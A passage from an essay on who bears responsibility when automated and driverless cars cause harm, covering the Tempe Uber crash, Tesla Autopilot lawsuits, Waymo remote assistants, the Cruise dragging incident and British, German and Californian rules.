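In the drone experiment, people made better decisions only when they had no real choice left. Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring a human supervisor makes sense in such a case. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that it sometimes does not. He discusses decision-support systems, which advise a person who then decides. People using these systems tend to mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the AI's advice less when it would help them most.

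Himmelreich concludes that people who recognise this weakness in themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He also concludes that if they don't make this commitment, other people are permitted to make it for them.

This would not remove everyone's responsibility. Odysseus gave up control of the ship for a while, but he was responsible for deciding to. Similarly, a hospital that tells its doctors to follow a program would have to show that the program was better than the doctors at the cases in question. If it was, the hospital made a reasonable choice, and it would be unfair to blame a doctor for obeying. If nobody had checked, the hospital would be to blame for the resulting mistakes.

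The argument is also weaker for cars than for advice. Himmelreich's decision-makers trust the machine too little in difficult cases, whereas a complacent driver trusts it too much, so a promise to defer to the machine would make the driver's error worse. Letting a car brake by itself makes sense when it is quicker and more reliable than the driver, but that doesn't justify stopping the driver from braking when the car has failed to notice a truck.

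Others reply that people supervise badly partly because of how their work is designed, and that better design can help. Sterz and colleagues suggest training operators on examples of the system's errors so that they can recognise such errors later. They also suggest showing operators the machine's output only after they have formed their own opinion, because seeing a number on the screen first can bias their judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends that people record their own view before they see the AI's. Like Himmelreich's commitment, this one is made in advance, but it protects the person's independent judgement rather than replacing it.

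Another method is to let people decide only where the machine's answer is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe programs that produce a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the right one is among them. If the set contains only one answer, the program acts on it, and if it contains several, a person chooses between them. On certain tasks, people and programs together were more accurate with this method.

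The reply works best where people have time to think. No screen layout can make a car stop in 59 metres if its driver needs 5 seconds to react. Sterz and colleagues admit that the benefits of training and similar measures have been inconsistent, and Gaube and colleagues accept that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Supervising may also erode the skills it requires. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent through practice, and that AI now does the tasks that gave them that practice. Better design might slow this, for example by having operators regularly do the task themselves.

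Operators can rarely make these changes. They don't choose the alarms, the length of their shifts or the speed of the vehicles, and they usually can't decide to let the machine run without them. A convincing reply therefore strengthens the case against managers who knew how to give their operators real control and didn't.

### Questions to ask about an operator

Nyholm's questions help identify who supervises a machine. The questions below help judge whether a particular operator had enough control to deserve blame for a particular harm.

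| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Would any action open to the operator have prevented the harm or made it less serious? | The operator is not directly to blame. Ask who left the operator without a working option. |
| Was there enough time to act after the danger became visible? | Ask who set the speed, the warnings and the conditions of use. |
| Could the operator notice the danger and understand what to do about it? | Ask whether the operator should have known more, and who provided the training and information. |
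| Could a normal person have stayed attentive in that job? | The lapse is largely excusable. Ask who designed the job and what they knew about its effects. |
| Was the operator trying to prevent harm? | If the operator also had the time, knowledge and power to prevent it, the blame is serious. |
| If the operator lacked control, was that for reasons outside the operator's own earlier choices? | The operator may be indirectly responsible, as a drunk driver is. |

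## Drivers and test drivers who watch an automated car

Someone in the driver's seat is better placed than most operators to pass these tests. The brake pedal works, the road is usually in view, and the driver needs nobody's permission to take over. But drivers tend to lack time or attention. Fatal crashes in Arizona, Florida and Texas left enough evidence to judge how much control each driver had.

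### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental driving system was driving a Volvo SUV along a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The car had recorded its sensor data, its speed and a video of Vasquez, so the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) could reconstruct the last seconds in detail:

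| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
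| 1.2 s | Registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

Vasquez first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

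Even after the system registered an emergency, it did not brake hard. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed a one-second delay in which the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this would avoid the collision, not if it would only make it less severe. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

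### What an attentive operator could have done

When the radar detected Herzberg, she was about 107 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at nearly 20 metres per second. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would need 28 metres to stop. By the formula for the time budget, an attentive operator had about 4 seconds to start braking. One who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have stopped with almost 50 metres to spare. Even one who first spent 2 seconds wondering whether the car would brake by itself could have stopped in time. When Vasquez looked up, the car was less than 20 metres away, and nobody could have stopped it in time.

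This calculation assumes that a person could have seen Herzberg in the dark, and a police test suggests that one could. Four nights after the crash, the police returned at the same hour. One officer stood on the road in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, while another drove the same SUV towards her and reported seeing her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Vasquez told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and the dashcam video shows her only about 2 seconds before the impact, but the camera was a poor guide to what a human eye could see.

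That was an easier task than Vasquez's, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew that somebody would be there. But even if a driver at normal speed could have seen Herzberg from only half that distance, the driver would still have had about 3.5 seconds to respond. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the view during the last 5.6 seconds, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

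Herzberg was probably already on the road when Vasquez looked down. At 5.6 seconds before the impact, Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median, roughly two seconds' walk. So Vasquez had no control in the last second because she had looked away, but she had it five seconds earlier. Her responsibility for the death depends on why she looked away.

### What Uber could have done

Uber had more ways to prevent the crash than Vasquez did, and most of them did not depend on anyone paying attention at 9:58 that evening.

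The most obvious option was to keep automatic emergency braking on. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. Uber's engineers resolved the conflict between Uber's radar and Volvo's within nine months by changing the frequency of their own. The conflict was therefore fixable, though the solution may not have been obvious beforehand.

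Uber could also have kept a second person in the car. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which let it run more test cars. The NTSB found that this put greater demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

Finally, Uber could have checked whether its operators were watching the road. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving division had no safety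 department and no formal safety plan.

Uber also could not say that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk was unforeseeable. It used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. Uber's software did not account for jaywalkers, so the operators' attention was the main protection for anyone crossing outside a crosswalk, yet Uber did little to check whether the operators were paying attention.

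The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's rules say that it does not assign fault, so the order of these findings is not a ranking of blame.

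### The prosecution of the operator

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was bound to happen eventually once it put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

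Uber had also given her the job of recording events on the tablet, but this does little to excuse her, because the tablet's data show that she did not use it in the last 19 minutes of the trip.

What she was looking at remains in dispute. Her personal phone streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole drive. She told NTSB investigators that this phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The difference matters for Uber's share of the blame, because watching a show would have been a private choice that broke a clear rule, whereas if she was reading work messages, she may have been responding to competing demands from Uber. The plea ended the case without a trial, which might have settled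 the point.

Convicting Vasquez seems defensible, because she could have prevented the death and knew it was her job to watch. Charging only her is harder to defend. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that blame for automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human, and Vasquez was nearer than the managers who removed her colleague. Uber could still be to blame even though it was not charged, because a criminal case against a company has to meet legal requirements that moral blame does not.

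### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury considered the responsibility of the driver and Tesla together. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

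At 62 mph, a car covers about 28 metres every second. An alert driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would need roughly 96 metres to stop, and the car travels about that far while a driver spends three or four seconds searching for something. McGee, like Vasquez, gave up control by looking away.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla must pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla argued that McGee deserved sole blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

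More than four-fifths of the money is punitive damages, which the jury meant to punish Tesla for its conduct, not to reflect its percentage share of responsibility for the crash. Tesla argued that Florida law requires "reckless disregard for human life" for punitive damages, and that it had shown none. The award therefore implies that the jurors thought Tesla was seriously to blame, not merely the party best able to pay.

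Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* identifies two main theories of what was wrong with the design. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed, and it did too little to make sure that they paid attention. (The plaintiffs' lawyers also criticised the name "Autopilot" for misleading people about what the system can do.)

Some of these theories explain this crash better than others. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and a warning that sounds after several seconds of inattention might have come too late for Benavides Leon. If Autopilot had refused to work on that road, McGee would have known he was driving the car himself, and he might have left the phone on the floor, or he might have reached for it anyway. Anyone who blames Tesla for this death, and not just for a bad design, has to think that a better design would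 probably have prevented it.

Marquette Law School also points out that the victim in this case was a bystander. In most fatal Autopilot crashes the driver dies, and in most US states a driver who was 67 percent responsible would collect nothing from Tesla. So a company could pay $243 million for a bystander's death and nothing for a driver's, even if it were equally to blame for both.

A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief asking the court to overturn the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on the electric-car site Electrek. That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million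 but would not affect the finding that Tesla was one-third responsible. The attorneys general's main argument is that very large awards discourage useful innovation. This concern, like Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's about heavy liability, has no bearing on whether Tesla was to blame.

Most cases of this kind never reach a jury. In September 2026, Tesla settled one about a driver who died in California in 2023 when his Model S, travelling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine parked across the lane. According to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the judge had allowed the family to argue that Tesla misled buyers about what Autopilot could do. A jury would have had to consider whether the driver watched the road less because of what Tesla had told him, but the confidential settlement left that question unresolved.

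### The Texas manslaughter charge

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but is still Level 2. He said he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

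Data from the car contradict the suggestion that FSD caused the crash. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that Butler had engaged FSD but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. According to court records cited in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the accelerator went all the way down within six seconds and nobody touched the brake.

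Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reports that the charge carries two to 20 years in prison. As of mid-July, he had not entered a plea and was in jail on a $150,000 bond. Covering Katy News gave his next court date as 10 August. Avila's family is suing Butler and Tesla. The NTSB has not determined the crash's probable cause, and said in June that its final report would take 12 to 24 months.

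The case shows why it is not enough to ask whether the automation was on. FSD was engaged, but if the data are right, the car sped up because someone's foot was on the accelerator. Since 2016, federal regulators have opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes that they believe involved driver assistance. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in which one of the systems was reportedly on. Such counts include both crashes like Brown's, in which the car drove into a truck while its driver was not watching, and crashes like Butler's, in which the driver may have been controlling the speed himself.

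Investigators can separate these cases using logs that show, among other things, which system was on, what the person did with the pedals and wheel, what the sensors detected, and when the car gave a warning. They can line up these records in time, as in the table for Tempe, to work out who could have changed the outcome at each moment.

Logs of this kind can't show why a person did something. If Butler really did lose consciousness and his foot slid onto the accelerator, he had no control over his actions. Unless he had reason to expect this, he would be no more to blame than a driver who has a first seizure at the wheel. A Tesla executive said that the pedal stayed down even after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). That would fit an unconscious driver at least as well as a reckless one.

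There is also evidence against a blackout. Medical tests for a seizure, stroke or heart attack were negative, no alcohol or street drugs were found in his system, and he denied feeling ill. Investigators say the steering wheel turned right where the route went left. They also found that he had searched the internet for complaints that FSD was "too timid". The searches suggest a motive for overriding it, but many drivers may find the system slow and still not floor the accelerator on a residential street. Video of the driver would be much more informative, as it was in Tempe.

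A log is good evidence about who had control only if somebody other than the maker can examine it. Tesla said within days that Butler had overridden FSD, and the NTSB later confirmed this from data recovered from the car. In Tempe, investigators compared Uber's data with data from Volvo's modules and found that they agreed. Logs are less reassuring when the company under suspicion holds the only copy. At the Benavides trial, there were suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, and Hill and Parkinson raise the problem that federal crash records are redacted.

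### Why people stop watching

Vigilance decline, like automation complacency, makes people watch a machine badly. Their attention fades during a long, uneventful watch. This can happen on a driver's first day, while complacency may take weeks to develop and then be present from the first minute of a shift.

The Tempe data fit complacency better. Vasquez put her phone in the centre console about 15 minutes before setting off, and the show started streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so monotony had not yet worn her down that evening. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

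The video shows that Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console, nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same road where she later hit Herzberg. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. Each glance that passed without incident may have made the next one seem safer.

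Vasquez took over quickly when the system warned her, about 19 minutes before the crash, that it was disengaging. She had control 3 seconds later, though one takeover is little evidence of how quickly operators respond in general. Uber's system sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. If it had warned her as soon as the radar detected something, 5.6 seconds before the impact, and she had again needed 3 seconds, she could have braked to a stop about 20 metres short of Herzberg. In Volvo's simulation, Volvo's warning came 2.5 seconds before the impact. That would have been too late for her to stop, though Volvo's automatic braking would have started 1.1 seconds after the warning.

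Research on how quickly drivers respond to a takeover request, such as the 2025 systematic review of control transitions, is of little use for understanding the Tempe crash, because the system did not register the danger until the last moment. The earlier alert may even have misled Vasquez if it taught her to expect one whenever she had to take over.

Uber's figure of 18 operators who broke the phone rule does not tell us how common such behaviour was. Because managers mostly watched videos after someone had reported a problem, they would have missed operators whom nobody reported, such as Vasquez. The true number could have been 20 or 200. (Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone.)

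### A choice, or a predictable result of the design

One could say that Vasquez and McGee are plainly responsible because they chose to look away. Both had a working brake, and neither had to pick up or look at a phone. The case is clearest for Vasquez, who had three weeks of training, was paid to watch the road, and knew the system was still under development. Uber had told her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, but she had set up a television show before starting the drive. On this view, complacency describes her state of mind but does not excuse her for looking away, just as speeding home safely a hundred times does not excuse a driver for speeding again.

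Others would say that much of the responsibility moves to the maker, because the design made inattention predictable. If a company has hundreds of people watch a machine that hardly ever fails, some will stop watching, and the company can expect deaths unless there is some other protection. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would add that a duty to pay attention is fair only if people can fulfil it.

Supporters of these views often cite the same fact, that many people look away. How often people look away is much better evidence of what the maker should have expected than of what the driver was able to do. If half of all operators used their phones, Uber should have expected it, but it would not follow that the operators couldn't help it. Most drivers sometimes speed, and we do not conclude that they are unable to slow down. To excuse a driver, we would need to know how well people watch when they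 are really trying.

Uber could have tested this fairly easily, because it already had a closed course and motorised dummies. It could have asked experienced operators, with their phones locked away, to watch the car drive itself for an hour, and then sent a dummy across the road without warning. If nearly all of them had braked in time, an operator who failed to see Herzberg because of a phone would have little excuse. If many had failed despite trying, Uber would deserve most of the blame for such failures.

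The evidence about the maker is different and includes how often people look away in ordinary use, what the company knew about this, and whether an affordable change would have helped. A company could compare operators who work alone with those who work in pairs, or switch on live monitoring in half of its cars and count long glances away from the road in both halves. After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced a second operator and live monitoring. If its records showed that long glances then became rare, this would suggest that the earlier arrangement was partly to blame.

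These are separate questions, and the answer to both can be yes. On the evidence from Tempe, Vasquez could have watched the road and chose not to, and Uber should have expected that some operators would do the same. Her fault does not reduce Uber's, because Uber was responsible for guarding against such faults. A driver's strongest excuse would be evidence that people fail even when they try to watch, but nothing about the phone in the console suggests that Vasquez was trying.

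Unlike Vasquez, private drivers have no comparable training and aren't paid to watch the car, and much of what they believe about it comes from the company that sold it. A driver who thinks Autopilot can handle an intersection, because of its name and the company's advertising, has a better excuse for a short glance away than a test driver does. The excuse is only partial because the driver has also accepted a notice to the contrary, and McGee would have known that no notice permitted him to search the floor at 62 mph.

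Carmakers can't supervise customers as closely as employers supervise staff, but they can decide where the system works and what it does when a driver looks away. They can also learn from far more driving than Uber could. In March 2026, US regulators stepped up an investigation that covers 3.2 million Teslas with FSD, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026). A driver can't find out how often the owners of those cars stop watching the road. If Tesla could find out and doesn't, it is in much the same position as a commander who refuses to read the reports about an ambulance.

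## Remote staff and companies behind driverless cars

When a robotaxi hits someone, there may be nobody on board who could have braked. The people supervising it are remote staff, who may work in another country, and the managers who decide where and how it drives. Remote staff can sometimes change what one car does next, while managers can change how every car drives but cannot intervene in the two seconds before a crash.

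### Driving a car remotely and advising it

Some remote staff drive the car, while others, called remote assistants, only advise. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, counts anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates the car remotely in real time as a remote driver, even if they do only part of the driving. A remote assistant may give the car a new goal or task.

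A remote driver is in much the same position as a driver in the car, but with a worse view and slower controls. If video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the driver and commands take as long to return, a car travelling at 65 mph covers more than 14 metres during the delay, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 10 mph it covers about 2 metres. This is a good reason to allow remote driving only at very low speeds.

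In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Tesla replied that its staff may drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Other companies rule out remote driving. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff at Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, can only offer suggestions, and that if a truck's request goes unanswered, it should pull over safely by itself.

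Waymo, which runs the largest of these robotaxi services, also insists that its remote staff only advise. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a specific question, and its software can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, where a specialist team handles collisions and talks to the police. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. This comes close to remote driving, but Waymo said it had used the tool only in training.

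An agent takes "a matter of seconds" to answer a car's request, and Waymo does not intend these requests to help a car avoid an imminent collision. So an agent has no control over most sudden crashes and may not know about them until they are over. Unlike the test driver in Tempe, whose job was to watch the road, a Waymo agent does not neglect a duty by failing to notice a pedestrian in front of a car that has sent no request.

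### A wrong answer in Austin

An agent has much more influence over a car that has stopped and is waiting for an answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

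Waymo's software is supposed to reject unsafe advice, but this safeguard works best when the car has information that the agent lacks. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist then rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin, the car relied on the agent for the same fact it needed to recognize that the advice was wrong. An agent who answers such a question has considerable control over what the car does next, even if the job title is "assistant".

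*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, uses the Austin case to question whether the cars really ignore dangerous advice. That doubt seems fair. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The licence question matters for Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who hold local licences, but this agent was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second seems unlikely to explain the mistake, because the bus was standing still with its signals on. An unclear picture or a hasty glance would explain it better.

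The agent may well deserve some blame. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the cause, and a fair judgement would depend on what the agent could see and how long they had to look. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and people would readily hold their drivers responsible.

Waymo had more opportunity to prevent the mistake. The school district had reported several earlier incidents, and in December 2025 Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars. It therefore knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. It could, for example, have required a second agent to confirm any "No" about a school bus. This might have delayed an empty car by half a minute, a delay worth accepting to protect children crossing the road.

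### How many cars one person can serve

An agent can look carefully only if there is time. Suppose one agent serves 40 cars, and each car sends a request every two hours that takes 1.5 minutes to handle. The agent gets 20 requests an hour, which take 30 minutes. With 80 cars, the agent gets 40 requests, which take the whole hour.

The person runs into trouble well before reaching 80 cars, because requests do not arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the person can start on a request:

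average wait = average length of a request × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

| Cars per person | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 0.5 minutes |
| 40 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 60 | 75% | 4.5 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 80 | 100% | No stable average, because the queue tends to keep growing |

These numbers are invented because the companies keep the real ones secret. All seven refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in, and Waymo also withheld its ratio of staff to cars. Dividing its 3,000 cars by 70 agents gives about 43 cars per agent, but some cars will be parked at any given time, and agents have different tasks. We can learn little about workload from this figure unless we also know how often the cars send requests for help.

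Suppose the agent is unsure about a school bus and wants another 20 seconds to look. That is easy with 40 cars, but with 80, an extra 20 seconds on every request would add 13 minutes of work to an hour that is already full. An agent who rushes and makes a mistake has a fairly good excuse, and most of the blame belongs to whoever assigned one person 80 cars.

Waymo judges its agents by the accuracy and speed of their answers. It decertifies them instantly for mistakes, and they need more training before they can return. Both policies are reasonable if agents have time to spare. If a shortage of staff leaves them too little time, they can be fast enough only by sacrificing accuracy, and they can then be decertified for mistakes the shortage caused.

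Waymo reduces the problem by sharing requests among its agents. If ten people together serve 400 cars, each is still busy half the time, but the average wait falls from 1.5 minutes to less than a second because somebody is nearly always free. Waymo also lets tired agents log out for a break.

Sharing does little good if all the cars need help at once. If all 400 cars sent a request at the same moment, the ten people would need an hour to answer them. Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

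No individual agent could have fixed this by working harder, but a manager can plan for it by keeping staff in reserve or withdrawing cars before the queue gets too long. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. A company that knows how to do this but leaves its staff overloaded has little excuse for the mistakes that follow.

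### Who answers under British, German and Californian law

Lawmakers have to decide who takes over a driver's legal duties. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides them among three parties. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, answers for how the car drives itself. A "user-in-charge" is a person in the car who is in a position to drive it. While the system is driving, this person cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives. They must still take over when the system properly requests it, and they keep other duties such as insuring the car. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, detecting and responding to any problems.

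Most of this scheme is not yet in force. The government plans to implement it in full in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

The immunity makes sense because the Act does not require the user to watch the road. But suppose the user looks up from a book, sees a child in front of the car and does nothing, despite having plenty of time to brake. The user might be immune from prosecution for the driving, but would still be very much to blame. The Act can therefore determine who is legally responsible without settling whether a supervisor is morally responsible.

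A 2021 German law requires driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but must respond when the vehicle signals a problem. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop safely instead. The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage even without proof of fault. A separate ordinance, in force since December 2025 for a five-year trial, covers remote driving.

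Naming a human supervisor ensures that the police will have somebody to question, even if that person could not have prevented the harm. If the vehicle sent no signal, or sent one while the supervisor was dealing with another vehicle, blaming the supervisor would be unfair, and investigators should look at how the company organised the work.

California's rules focus on the company, which they call the manufacturer. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules on 28 April 2026, some taking effect at once and others later. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence, which can be foreign. They must be able to immobilise the car and follow instructions from emergency crews. The same requirements apply to cars in testing and in commercial service. The power cut makes the requirement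 that companies answer emergency calls within 30 seconds look especially useful.

Since 1 July 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours. The California State Assembly paper identifies the lack of a set penalty as a weakness of the notice. A human driver who gets a ticket has to pay a fine, and can lose their licence after several tickets. The DMV, however, can suspend or revoke a company's permit, and can now also limit the size of its fleet or the places, hours and weather in which its cars may drive.

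### The Cruise crash and the video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and stopped, but then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The driver who fled is plainly the most to blame for the original collision. Cruise's responsibility for the second impact depends on whether its car could have braked sooner. The dragging must be judged separately because it happened after the car had stopped. Cruise had designed the car to pull over after certain collisions, which is sensible only if the car can detect whether someone is underneath it. Cruise's engineers could not intervene during those few seconds, so they are at most indirectly responsible, for failing to prepare for such a case.

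According to Waymo's letter, its cars will also pull over after a collision, whether or not an agent confirms it. In a later crash in Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a student, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that an agent called the emergency number and then directed the car to the kerb. The agent could not have prevented the impact, but could keep the car from causing a second injury.

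The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash to regulators by pausing the video before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to show regulators the whole video over a poor connection but had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

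There is no responsibility gap in how Cruise reported the crash. Its managers knew the car had dragged the pedestrian and had days to describe this accurately, although nobody at the company could have reacted within a second to save the pedestrian. No machine decided for them what to report. They would be to blame for hiding part of the crash even if it had been a pure accident.

A company's blame for misreporting a crash is separate from its blame for the injury. If Cruise had shown the whole video at once, the pedestrian would have been just as badly hurt, and people would still have needed to ask whether the car should have been on the road. A company with an excellent excuse for a crash can also lose its permit for lying about it. Regulators have good reason to punish such lies severely, because they usually depend on the company's own data to find out who had control, as does anyone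 else who wants to assign blame fairly. The UK's Act makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, and extends this liability to a named manager.

Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

The DMV has since used its newer powers against Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in other states too, but kept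 driving on city streets.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo replied that the incident on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. California's rules, however, define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood that severe injury may occur before an investigation can be completed. The DMV therefore did not have to wait until a car hit a construction worker, or show that anyone at Waymo had been careless.

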